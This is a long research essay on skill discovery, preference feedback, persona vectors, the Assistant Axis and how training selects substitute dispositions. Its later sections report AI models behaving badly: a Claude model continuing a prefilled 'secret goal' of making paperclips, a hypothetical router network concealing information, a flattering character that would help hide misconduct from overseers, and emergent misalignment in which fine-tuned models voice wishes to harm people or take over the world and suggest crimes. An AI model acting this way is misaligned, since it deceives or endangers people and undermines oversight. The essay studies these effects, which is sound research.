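In *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) analyze an idealized version of methods like DIAYN. They assume finitely many states and actions, and a reward r(s) that depends only on the state. They describe each policy by ρ(s), the share of time it spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. The policy's expected reward is then the weighted sum Σ ρ(s)r(s).

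The achievable values of ρ form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners. A weighted sum always reaches its maximum at some corner, and each corner is the best choice for some reward function, so a complete repertoire would need a skill at every corner.

Skill discovery instead maximizes the mutual information between skills and states, which is the average KL divergence between each skill's ρ and the average ρ of all the skills. This puts every discovered skill at a corner, where it is optimal for some task. It also puts all the skills at the same distance from the average, which limits their number. With |S| states, the average has |S| − 1 free values, and the shared distance is one more unknown. Each skill imposes one equation on these |S| unknowns, so barring special coincidences there are at most |S| distinct skills.

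The polytope can have up to |A|^|S| corners, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| is the number of states. With ten states and four actions, the method learns at most ten distinct skills, while the polytope can have as many as 1,048,576 corners. Adding more codes only produces duplicates. In one example with three states, the method finds just two skills. Eysenbach and colleagues also show that adding actions to the objective, or rewarding the robot for reaching each state-action pair, can still miss corners.

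So for many reward functions, the best discovered skill is not the best possible behavior. The theorem counts missing optima but does not measure how much reward the robot loses by using a neighboring skill, which could be a lot or very little.

The skills are more promising as a starting point for further training. Suppose the robot begins with the average state distribution ρ̄, which it can produce by drawing a skill at random and running it. The analysis measures the cost of adapting to a new task as the remaining shortfall in reward plus the KL divergence from ρ̄. The solution is

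ρ*(s) ∝ ρ̄(s) · exp(r(s))

This is the same reweighting formula as before, with states in place of replies and β equal to 1. If an adversary chooses the reward function, no starting distribution has a lower worst-case cost than ρ̄. Maximizing mutual information pushes the skills apart, but it also moves their average closer to the most distant achievable behavior.

This result assumes a learner that can change its state distribution directly. A real learner has to explore and adjust network parameters, and Eysenbach and colleagues call their model of adaptation somewhat unrealistic. The 2018 experiments still give some practical support for using skills as a starting point. The half cheetah, hopper and ant all learned their benchmark tasks faster when they started from their highest-reward skill than when they started from random parameters. However, this comparison didn't count the pretraining,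 and it started from one skill instead of the average.

### Feedback while the skills are forming

Feedback can also shape which skills a robot learns in the first place. In *Skill Preferences*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained a simulated kitchen arm on 601 expert trajectories mixed with 601 random ones. A simulated teacher labeled 120 of the trajectories as structured or noisy, and a classifier learned from those labels to classify the rest. The researchers then trained a network to turn ten-step action sequences into skill codes and back, giving more weight to sequences classified as structured.

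The ideal solution again reweights the recorded action sequences, multiplying each one's frequency by exp(ω/T), where ω is the log of the classifier's approval probability and T is a temperature. The labels helped filter out noise, but movements that were never in the recordings still have zero probability.

A second controller then learned which skills to run, using rewards based on further comparisons from the simulated teacher. Each of the six tasks involved one to three steps, such as opening a microwave and moving a kettle. Most tasks needed 300 to 1,000 labels at this stage. On five of the six, the arm eventually matched a system that had clean expert data and the true reward.

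When Wang and colleagues extracted skills without the first set of labels but kept the later feedback, the arm solved none of the tasks. The recordings still contained the expert movements, but the skills built from the unfiltered mixture were too poor for the later feedback to help. Tripling the number of labels in the full method made little difference, though most tasks left little room for improvement.

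*Controlled Diversity with Preference* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2023) used feedback while the robot was still exploring. The method trained a reward model on simulated comparisons and looked for distinct skills only among states that the model scored above a threshold. In one test, the simulated teacher preferred a half cheetah that moved backwards. When the method distinguished skills by raw joint positions and velocities, the robot learned nothing relevant. Skills distinguished this way often end in static poses that a discriminator can easily separate but that look much alike to a person.

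The method worked better when it distinguished skills by the reward model's last hidden layer. The half cheetah then learned to run backwards at different speeds, much as it did when the researchers set the method to use velocity. So the comparisons supplied information about which differences between skills mattered, as well as which skills were better. With a higher threshold, the robot traveled farther, but its skills varied most in speed at an intermediate threshold. The study's evidence that the skills are useful comes mostly from pictures of the trajectories.

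Comparisons become less useful when people want several kinds of behavior. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026), in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, asked for labels instead, such as "running", "backflip" or "irrelevant". In their model of how queries arise, the chance that a comparison gives information about a wanted behavior shrinks in proportion to the number of behavior types, while the chance that a label does so stays the same. They tested this in a circular room with 2 to 16 target sectors. With four or more sectors, skills trained on comparisons covered the targets much less well than skills trained on labels.

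They also ran the method on four simulated bodies with 1,400 simulated labels each. When they chose clips for labeling at random, only 15 percent of the labels for the Quadruped and 2 percent for the Hopper fell into a relevant category. A sampler that used earlier labels to find promising clips raised the share above 50 percent for all four bodies. But the robot must first produce some relevant behavior for the sampler to learn from, so the method starts with a period of exploration without feedback.

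After fine-tuning on the final tasks, the label-trained skills generally outperformed those from every other method tested. Without fine-tuning, the advantage over the group's earlier preference-based method was less certain. In a small trial of human labeling, the researchers gave 400 labels themselves in about 20 minutes. Their labels disagreed with the simulated ones 30 percent of the time, though the resulting skills looked similar.

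### Choosing a task code from preferences

*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, June 2026) uses a continuous vector z with up to a few hundred components as the skill code, instead of one of fifty numbers. The method first learns two functions from recorded movement, without rewards. B(s) turns a state into a vector. F(s, a, z) summarizes which states the robot will visit if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy for z. That policy chooses the action with the highest predicted value, which is the inner product of F(s, a, z) and z.

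If the reward function is known, the right code is the average of B(s) · r(s) over the recorded data. If the learned functions were perfect, this code would give an optimal policy for any reward, and the repertoire gap would be zero. Real versions use vectors of limited dimension and limited data, so they don't guarantee this.

When only preferences are available, the method looks for a z that points toward the B vectors of preferred clips and away from those of rejected clips. Yang and colleagues show that this search is convex as long as B stays frozen, so it cannot get stuck at a poor local solution. They compared the frozen version with one that also fine-tuned F, B and the policy. Both versions used 2,000 simulated comparisons, with four tasks in each domain and five runs per task. In a second setup, they used true rewards to choose z for the frozen system.

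| Domain | Frozen, code from preferences | Fine-tuned on preferences | Second setup: frozen, code from true rewards | Second setup: fine-tuned on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 424 | 622 | 386 | 645 |
| Walker | 533 | 763 | 720 | 699 |
| Quadruped | 663 | 847 | 562 | 826 |
| PointMass | 69 | 571 | 399 | 501 |

The figures are average scores out of 1,000. The 424 for Cheetah is the mean of the four task scores in the paper, although the paper's summary line lists 345.

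Fine-tuning helped in every domain, but the reason seems to differ. In PointMass, where a point moves to one of four corners, true rewards led to far better codes in the frozen system than preferences did. The difference in Walker was smaller but in the same direction, so much of the shortfall in these two domains was probably a selection gap. In Cheetah and Quadruped, true rewards did no better than preferences, and fine-tuning in the second setup added about 260 points, which is consistent with a repertoire gap. This division is rough because the two setups used different amounts and kinds of data, and the formula for z may not find the best code available in an imperfect system.

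Neither version regularly reached the bottom-right corner in PointMass. With 2,000 comparisons, the frozen system scored 12 and the fine-tuned one 6. Yang and colleagues attribute this mainly to recordings that seldom cover that area and to preferences that provide little information about it. The number of comparisons mattered much less on Quadruped, where cutting it from 2,000 to 200 reduced the fine-tuned system's performance by about 10 percent.

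### Coding agents with a library of skills

A repertoire can also be a library of code. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, November 2026) gave coding agents a library of general robot skills, such as grasping and motion planning, along with task-specific skills written by experts. Each agent wrote a program for a simulated robot arm, received a report on the program's performance, and revised it twice. The five tasks included hanging a tool, packing syringes and inserting a USB-C plug.

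Several agents started at nearly the same success rate and then diverged. On new instances of the tasks, Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort setting improved from 45 to 74 percent success, and Claude Fable 5.1 from 44 to 64 percent. GPT-6 Astra rose only from 43 to 48 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 45 to 46 percent. Programs written by people succeeded 82 percent of the time.

Chen and colleagues traced each line of the agents' first programs to its source. New code made up 24 percent of the lines for Opus 5 at its highest setting, 18 percent for Opus 5.5 and 12 percent for Fable 5.1. It made up only 4 to 7 percent for Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Astra, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, which finished with success rates of 44 to 48 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that weaker models stay within the expert skills they are given, while stronger models build on them.

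The evidence for this is a correlation across a few models. The researchers counted new code before any feedback arrived, so a high share may only reflect a more capable programmer. The supplied library was also sufficient for the tasks, so agents could succeed without inventing a skill. They often needed to adapt one, however, and some could not. On tool hanging, Opus 5 at high effort improved from 25 to 97 percent, while Sonnet 5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4 stayed at zero.

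The content of the feedback also mattered. In a separate test with Opus 5, the agent succeeded at tool hanging 7 percent of the time when it received reports on each whole episode, because it kept revising the final reach when the error was an earlier misjudgment of where the wrench's ring was. Reports on each skill revealed that error, and success rose to 90 percent. A single score for the episode could not have revealed it, however many times the agent received it.

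Even detailed feedback did not always lead to the missing behavior. Packing a 150-millimeter syringe through a 55-millimeter opening requires a plan that treats the syringe as part of the moving arm. The human program had such a plan, but without the expert skills, none of the agents built an equivalent, and 17 of 19 first programs carried or released the syringe flat over the opening. After feedback, agents often added fixed clearances, staging heights and retries instead of a general way to avoid collisions.

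### What carries over to language models

The closest language-model equivalent of a frozen robot policy is a model with fixed weights whose developers choose among system prompts or keep the best of several samples. The two-part shortfall applies directly to such a model. Preference data also have the same limitation in both settings, since a rater who picks the better of two replies doesn't say whether either was what the developers wanted. The kitchen experiment did not test text, but it makes it plausible that feedback on language models also works better when developers clean up the earlier training data first.

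The limit on the number of skills does not carry over to language models, because it comes from training skills to be distinguishable by the states they visit, whereas pretraining teaches a model to predict text. A language model has no fixed list of codes and can combine pieces of behavior in ways no designer listed, so its effective support describes its repertoire better than a list of skills would. Post-training usually changes the model's weights, so it resembles the fine-tuned system of Yang and colleagues more than the frozen one, and it may narrow the repertoire gap as well as the selection gap.

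An AI system's dispositions are also harder to judge than a robot's walking speed. Someone who wants a robot to walk at 3 meters per second can measure its best skill and find that it reaches only 2. But a polite reply about retraining doesn't let anyone measure the system's disposition in the same way.

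## Are an assistant's traits already in the language model before feedback?

Researchers can't go through a language model's traits one by one, as they can with a robot's skill codes, but they can look for traits in the numbers the model computes as it reads and writes. If the same trait appears in those numbers before and after feedback training, the feedback probably didn't create it.

### The persona selection model

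The main argument for expecting an assistant's traits to exist before feedback is the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues set out in February 2026. According to this model, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, or personas, based on the real people, fictional characters and AI systems in its data. Post-training then elicits and refines one of these characters, the Assistant. People who chat with an AI assistant mostly interact with this character.

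Under this model, each training example is evidence about who the Assistant is. In the strictest version, training on reply y to message x changes the probability of each character according to Bayes' rule:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(character) · P(y | x, character)

The first factor on the right is the character's probability before the example, and the second is how likely that character is to answer x with y. A character that starts with almost no probability stays improbable unless the examples strongly favor it over all the others, just as a rare reply does in the reweighting formula. Marks and colleagues think this strict version is somewhat overstated.

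Some of Marks and colleagues' evidence comes from assistant behavior that probably nobody trained. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". In another test, the researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, and the model continued with "making paperclips". Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this particular goal. Paperclips are a stock example in stories about AI takeover, and the model seems to have taken the goal from its pretraining text.

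The selection model allows for refinement and new abilities as well as choosing from a fixed list. For example, no character in the pretraining data knows Anthropic's format for calling software tools, so a Claude model has to learn it later. Marks and colleagues also cite a search for features, the patterns of activity that stand for particular concepts, which found that under 1 percent were specific to the post-trained model. These new features often concern refusals, false information or questions about the model's own emotions. Even a small share could matter a great deal, because in these situations an AI assistant may need to behave unlike any character it has read about. The figure may also be too low if current tools find features learned in pretraining more easily.

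Refinement can also combine characters. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the Assistant as assembled from fragments of many speakers' personas, inheriting whatever values they contain. It defines a persona by consistent values across situations, a stricter standard than a recognizable tone of voice. Such an Assistant might get its politeness from one kind of speaker and its attitude to being switched off from another.

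### Extracting a trait and adding it back

As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations. We can picture each list as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced a way to find the direction in this space that corresponds to a trait:

1. Write instructions that ask for the trait, such as malice, and others that ask for its opposite.
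2. Have the model answer the same questions under both kinds of instruction.
3. Have a second model score each answer for how strongly it shows the intended behavior and for coherence, and discard answers with low scores.
4. Average the activations over the remaining answers of each kind, and subtract one average from the other.

The result is the persona vector:

v = h̄⁺ − h̄⁻

Here h̄⁺ is the average activation when the model shows the trait, and h̄⁻ is the average when it shows the opposite. *Persona Matters* (2026) applies the method to seven traits chosen for their relevance to education. It keeps only answers that score at least 50 out of 100 on both scales.

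To steer a model, researchers add the vector to the activations at one layer while the model writes. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, use this version:

h ← h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Dividing v by its length ‖v‖ leaves only its direction. μ is the average length of the activations at that layer, and c sets the steering strength. When c is 0.5, steering adds a vector half as long as a typical activation, which is a large change.

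According to Marks and colleagues, Chen's group found that such vectors can make a model more malicious, more sycophantic or more likely to make things up. Prompts and fine-tuning data both moved models along the same directions. This supports the idea of selection, because training changed the model in a way that a prompt already could. The vector for evil could also be split into narrower features for psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories, and these features responded to pretraining text on the same subjects. But the method was designed for models that had already learned to follow instructions, so it doesn't show when the vectors first form.

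### The Assistant Axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extended the method from single traits to whole characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive, and answer the same 240 questions under five instructions for each role. A judge model removed the answers that didn't fit the role, and the researchers averaged the activations for the rest to get a vector for each role.

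The researchers then found the direction along which the role vectors differ most. In all three models, it ran from dramatic or fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The models' ordinary assistant voice was almost at the professional end. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the average activation in that voice minus the average across the fully played roles, which gives nearly the same direction.

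Steering along the axis changed how the model identified itself. When prompted to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally answered that it was a language model developed in China, but when steered away from the Assistant, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. Steering toward the Assistant made the models less likely to give harmful answers when prompted to play a harmful character.

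Marks and colleagues take the axis as evidence that post-training selects a region in an existing space of characters. Two experiments on base models support this, though each is fairly narrow. In the first, Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma role-play answers written by the finished version. The main directions of variation were nearly identical in the two models. This suggests that the base model represents the differences between these characters when it processes their answers, but the experiment doesn't show that it would write such answers itself.

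In the second experiment, Lu and colleagues took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, added it to the corresponding base models, and had those models complete phrases such as "My job is to". The steered models described supportive professions, such as therapist and consultant, more often and religious callings less often. They conclude that the axis mainly comes from helpful human characters and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, during post-training. If so, the Assistant's helpfulness was already in the base model before post-training.

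Post-training doesn't remove the other characters either. In simulated conversations, the models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing tasks but drifted away when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them about their own awareness. Lu and colleagues write that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. Preventing activations from falling below a chosen point on the axis limited the drift and reduced harmful answers to role-play prompts by nearly 60 percent, without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

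However, a character's position on the axis is weak evidence of its values. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon role led to more harmful answers. Similarly, an assistant that supports human oversight and one that merely obeys might both be at the Assistant end. Lu and colleagues also note that they tested no frontier or reasoning models, and that a single straight line probably misses some of what makes up the Assistant.

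### Traits traced through pretraining

Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested more directly whether traits come before feedback. They took 17 copies of Olmo 3 7B, saved from the first few billion tokens of pretraining to the end at about six trillion, and tried to extract persona vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humor from each.

A base model has no training in following instructions, so the researchers described a character, Alex, who wanted to cause harm in one description and to help people in another. The model then continued a sentence such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside". It wrote 100 continuations of up to 64 tokens for each trait, and a GPT model filtered them for the trait and for coherence. To test each vector, the researchers used it to steer the model on 20 other prompts that didn't describe Alex's character.

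Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22 percent of pretraining, about 13 billion tokens. They may have formed earlier, but extraction only works once the model can write coherent text. At 21 billion tokens, the unsteered model wrote that Alex would deal with business competitors by making things nobody else could make, but with the evil vector added, it wrote that he would have to kill them.

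Random directions of the same size and vectors made from the same texts with shuffled labels had almost no effect on the traits. The real vectors had effects three to ten times as large, which rules out the explanation that any strong disturbance makes the model sound malicious or rude. The average effects were still modest. At the end of pretraining, adding the evil vector raised the average evil score from 1.5 to 12.7 out of 100 on prompts in the format used to extract it, and scores varied widely between continuations.

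The traits developed at different times. The evil vector reached nearly its full effect by about 12 billion tokens, while humor barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that malice is simple and common online, whereas humor requires a better grasp of how people use language. Pretraining text is also full of jokes, so being common in the data wasn't enough to make humor easy to extract from a model of this size.

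#### From the base model to the finished one

Vectors taken from early in pretraining still worked on the finished Olmo 3 assistant, and later ones tended to work better. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets the persona and "post-training only tunes its volume".

They also steered the model after each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning weakened the effect of the impoliteness vector, as might be expected from training on polite demonstrations. The effects of the evil and sycophancy vectors did not fall until the DPO stage, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards reduced them slightly further. The researchers therefore attribute most of the suppression of these traits to the DPO stage.

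A smaller steering effect isn't enough to show that DPO made the model less sycophantic. Moskvoretskii and colleagues measure the difference between the steered and unsteered scores. That difference shrinks if the vector loses its power, or if the unsteered model is already more sycophantic and its score has less room to rise. Their result is therefore compatible with that of another paper. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that the same family's 7-billion-parameter model sided with users more than twice as often after DPO.

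The claim that the same direction persists also needs qualification, because the direction changed a good deal during training. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The earliest usable vectors had a similarity of about 0.3 to the vectors at the end of pretraining, or an angle of roughly 73 degrees. The early and late vectors are still clearly related, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions would almost always be much closer to a right angle.

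The content of the traits also changed, with more of the texts behind the evil vector showing sadism and fewer of those behind the sycophancy vector avoiding a problem by being indirect. Vectors for evil extracted separately from character descriptions, dialogues and short stories had similarities below 0.5 to each other, although each could steer the model in all three formats. "Evil" in these experiments is therefore better described as a group of related directions than as a single direction.

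A second model, Apertus-8B, gave broadly similar results. Its earliest available copy had already been trained on 210 billion tokens, or 1.4 percent of its pretraining, so it couldn't confirm the very early start. Vectors for impoliteness and sycophancy mostly carried over to the finished model, but vectors for evil from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on it. Apertus was also easier to steer toward humor than Olmo, though prompts rarely made it funny until late in pretraining.

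### What the method can't find

These experiments make a good case that some traits of finished assistants start in pretraining, but they don't show that every trait does. Malice, flattery, rudeness and jokes are common in novels and online arguments, so we would expect a model trained on such text to represent them. A willingness to be switched off that comes from valuing human oversight is much rarer in text, so finding the other four traits tells us very little about whether the model also represents this one.

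The extraction method also leaves out traits that a model lacks, because a vector requires texts that show the trait and the researchers discard texts that don't. If a model showed a trait in one of every thousand continuations, even when prompted for it, a set of 100 would have less than a 10 percent chance of containing an example. Lu and colleagues generated 1,200 answers for each role and required at least ten acceptable ones, but a role this rare would yield about one. Their map of a model's characters therefore excludes roles that the model can't play.

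A failed extraction doesn't prove that the trait is absent, because a different format may work much better. In Moskvoretskii and colleagues' experiments with the trait "evil", 72 percent of the texts from character descriptions passed the filter, compared with 28 percent from stories and 14 percent from dialogues.

The opposite error may be harder to notice. Suppose researchers want a vector for accepting correction out of respect for oversight, and they describe a character who does so. The model writes a hundred agreeable replies, and the judge accepts them all. If 90 of them come from something closer to plain servility, the average behind the vector is

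h̄⁺ = 0.9 · h̄(servile) + 0.1 · h̄(corrigible)

Steering with this vector would make the model more agreeable about correction, so the experiment would look like a success even though the vector mostly represented servility rather than real support for oversight. This is less of a problem with malice and rudeness, which a judge can usually recognize in a sentence or two. To tell servility from real support, a judge may need to see several situations in which they lead to different behavior, and that is hard to fit into 64 tokens about one situation.

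A model may also represent a trait that it rarely shows. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect emotion from a model's activations. The probes worked as well on base models as on instruction-tuned ones, which suggests that the models learned to represent emotion in pretraining. But a model needs to recognize anger to predict what an angry character will say next, even if it never speaks angrily as the Assistant. A probe can detect information that the model doesn't use in its answers.

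Steering gives stronger evidence than a probe because it changes what the model writes. But it may push the activations much harder than an ordinary prompt does, so a behavior that appears under steering might never appear in the samples that receive feedback. To show that feedback could have selected a trait, researchers would have to find the trait without steering, under the prompts used in training.

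Even so, feedback might produce an unusual trait by combining parts the model already has. The evil vector contained narrower features, and a base model may well have the parts of a corrigible character, such as honesty, patience and trust in fair institutions. The experiments so far haven't tested this, since all four traits that Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed were already familiar.

### How complete is the persona account?

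Even if researchers could find every trait of the Assistant, something else in the network might also influence its behavior. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of that behavior the Assistant explains, and describe a range of views.

The operating-system view, at one end of the range, compares the network to a neutral simulator. On this view, the Assistant has goals but the simulator, like the laws of physics, does not. In a looser version, post-training can add simple machinery, such as a filter that blocks sexual content, but nothing that pursues goals. If this view is right, making the AI system safe would mostly mean making the Assistant safe.

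The opposite view is named after the shoggoth, a tentacled alien creature shown wearing a friendly mask in a popular picture of language models. On this view, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only because that serves them. Its goals might be nothing like a person's, and it could stop playing the Assistant in a situation far from its training. Even someone who knew the Assistant well might then fail to predict what the system will do.

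The router view lies between these. Post-training might teach the network a simple rule for choosing which character to play, and the rule could serve an aim that none of the characters has. Marks and colleagues imagine a network with two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Trainers want an assistant that is well informed but denies knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it could play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob when the Olympics come up. Bob would answer sincerely, but the system as a whole would still be concealing information it could give as Alice.

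A router could produce the polite reply about retraining in the same way. The network might play a cooperative character when a message mentions retraining and a more stubborn one during a long task. Feedback on the polite reply would then have selected this switching rule instead of a character who accepts correction, and testers who asked only about retraining would never see the difference.

#### Evidence from outside the Assistant's replies

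Researchers can test these views by looking at text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. When Claude Opus 4.6 continued the unformatted cat-poem request as a notebook file, the continuation showed no sign of a hidden purpose, which counts against the stronger shoggoth views.

Another experiment gave a more mixed result. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user promised to flip a coin, then ask for help with a harmless probability problem if it landed heads or a program to poison a city's water supply if it landed tails. They stopped the message just before the outcome and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue it. The model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it systematically favored the outcome that led to the Assistant's preferred task, while its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability.

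Post-training had therefore changed more than what the Assistant says. Supporters of the shoggoth view can say that the network itself has acquired preferences, and supporters of the operating-system view can say that the Assistant's traits leak into other characters. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations do much to decide between the views. An account that can fit so many results is useful for generating ideas but hard to refute. Predictions made before an experiment would test it better.

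#### More training and more capable systems

Marks and colleagues give two reasons why the persona account might be nearly complete. Post-training may teach relatively little that is new, and reusing the characters from pretraining may be the easiest way for a network to fit the training data. They compare this reuse to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different animals instead of producing a new set each time. But they also point out that networks with no pretraining have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, so goal-directed behavior doesn't require a human-like character.

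They expect the first reason to weaken as post-training grows, because more training gives a network more opportunity to learn goal-directed behavior that doesn't belong to any character. They are less sure about the second. Human-like characters might be a poor fit for a system that reads genomic data or runs hundreds of factories, but each generation of AI models also learns from text about the previous one. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and in their experience the persona account didn't become a worse guide to how assistants behave. They think it could plausibly remain as useful as it has been or become much less useful.

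*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that the approach fails for artificial superintelligence (ASI) even if the persona account is roughly true today. No pretraining data contain a real superintelligence with good values, so a network trained to that level would have to extrapolate from the characters it knows. The essay argues that there is no reason to expect the network to end up with the values people develop by living and reflecting, because it would be trained on something more like endless programming and math problems. The discussion of *Taking the Training Wheels Off*, an essay about aligning language models without personas, raises a similar long-term doubt about whether the values and reasoning of good people can be extended far beyond the situations they come from.

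This is the most extreme form of the missing-behavior problem, and for now it rests on argument rather than experiment. One reply to *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* points out that people who made themselves superintelligent would have no good example to follow either. Another argues that a model's character probably wouldn't change suddenly at some level of ability, and that the traits training has strengthened would probably persist. On that view, the greater danger is a character that behaved well only because it lacked the power to do otherwise. Its values would have been wrong throughout training, and more power would only let it act on them.

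## What does feedback select when it misses the intended behavior?

When feedback can't select the target behavior, it strengthens the behavior with the best combination of starting probability and reward on the training cases. That behavior may have little in common with the target outside those cases.

### Which substitute is nearest

The reweighting formula multiplies each behavior's starting probability by exp(R/β). The behavior b that ends up most common is therefore the one with the highest value of

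R(b) − β · log(1/π₀(b))

This is the reward for b minus the KL penalty for moving the model entirely to b. If b is a disposition, R(b) can stand for the average reward over all the training prompts, and π₀(b) for how often the reference model plays a character with that disposition. The calculation then assumes that the model picks one character and keeps it for every prompt, but real models may not do this.

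Suppose trainers reward polite acceptance of correction, β is 0.1, and the reference model starts with this mixture of characters (the missing 9.9 percent earns nothing):

| Character | Starting share | Average reward | Reward minus penalty | Share at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supports oversight (the target) | 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.8% |
| Servile | 10% | 0.95 | 0.72 | 47% |
| Flatterer | 30% | 0.85 | 0.73 | 52% |
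| Objects openly | 50% | 0.10 | 0.03 | under 0.1% |

The flatterer is the nearest, although it earns less than the other two agreeable characters. If a user asked for help hiding a model's misconduct from the people who oversee it, the flatterer would help and the supporter of oversight would refuse. That difference doesn't affect the table because no training prompt contained such a request.

Training moves toward this outcome in small steps. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive how much a trait spreads in each one. Let s be 1 for a reply that shows the trait and 0 for one that doesn't, and let ω be the factor by which the step changes a reply's probability. The trait's frequency T then changes by

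ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

If half of a model's replies are flattering, and a training step makes each of those 20 percent more likely and every other reply 20 percent less likely, the covariance is 0.1 and flattery rises from 50 to 60 percent of replies. This can happen even if the scorer doesn't reward flattery itself, as long as flattering replies tend to have something else that it does reward.

Soubki and colleagues compare the effect to a Soviet experiment in which Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes only for tameness and, within a few generations, also got floppy ears and curled tails. George Price published the same equation in 1970 to describe natural selection. The full equation has a second term for traits whose measurement shifts as the model changes, but it is zero for any trait a judge can determine from the text.

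The equation also covers missing behavior, because if no reply shows a trait, s is 0 for every reply and the covariance is also 0. Soubki and colleagues simulated a simple learner with 512 prompts and 16 possible replies to each. A trait that the reward ignored became more common when it tended to appear in good replies and less common when it tended to appear in bad ones, but a trait that no reply showed couldn't change. The equation accounts for changes between two saved copies of a model and doesn't predict how training will proceed. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

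### Three ways to miss the target

Training can end on a substitute for three different reasons, and from outside the results look alike.

In a repertoire failure, the system never produces the target behavior within the sampling budget, so feedback can't strengthen it. In a feedback failure, the system does produce the target, but the scores don't favor it over a substitute, or don't favor it by enough. In a search failure, the scores clearly favor the target, but training still settles on a substitute, perhaps because of an unlucky start or too little exploration.

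Each kind of failure has a different remedy. A repertoire failure requires new demonstrations, new pretraining data or some other source of the behavior. Better comparisons can correct a feedback failure, and more varied sampling or another training run may correct a search failure. Developers who mistake a feedback failure for a repertoire failure could spend months on new training data when a few well-chosen test questions would have been enough.

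Real cases can be mixed. The model in the table occasionally plays the supporter of oversight, and that character earns 0.15 more reward than the flatterer. But the flatterer is 300 times as common at the start, so the supporter would need an advantage of 0.57 to become equally common. Trainers could fix this with a scorer that gives the flatterer lower scores or a reference model that plays the supporter more often.

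The simulated half cheetah's inability to copy a handstand is a fairly clear repertoire failure, since researchers could inspect every skill it had. None of the language-model cases below is as clear, and most look like feedback failures. They are good evidence about which substitutes training favors, but they don't establish that the intended behavior was missing.

### Narrow training and a broadly bad character

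In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned language models on coding requests answered with insecure code. The models learned to write insecure code, as expected, but they also began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including statements about wanting to harm people or take over the world. This effect is called emergent misalignment.

According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model. It did not appear in models fine-tuned on secure code. It also did not appear when the training data presented the insecure code as educational, so insecure code alone can't explain it.

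In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the coding experiment and added advice in eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, math and science. For each field, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions and give each one a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers and tested the copies on 44 unrelated prompts. They counted a response as misaligned if it showed malicious intent toward people or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

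Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, one copy trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than absurdly wrong advice. The researchers also fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. It scored 7 percent on the misalignment test beforehand because of bad answers in a few narrow areas. Fine-tuning made it about as broadly misaligned as it made the ordinary version.

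#### The same effect from reward alone

Supervised examples contain a lot of information, and wrong answers written by another model might carry traces of that model's character, whereas a reward is a single number. Wang and colleagues therefore ran reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers in four of the domains. Misalignment grew during training, and they conclude that a broadly bad character is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

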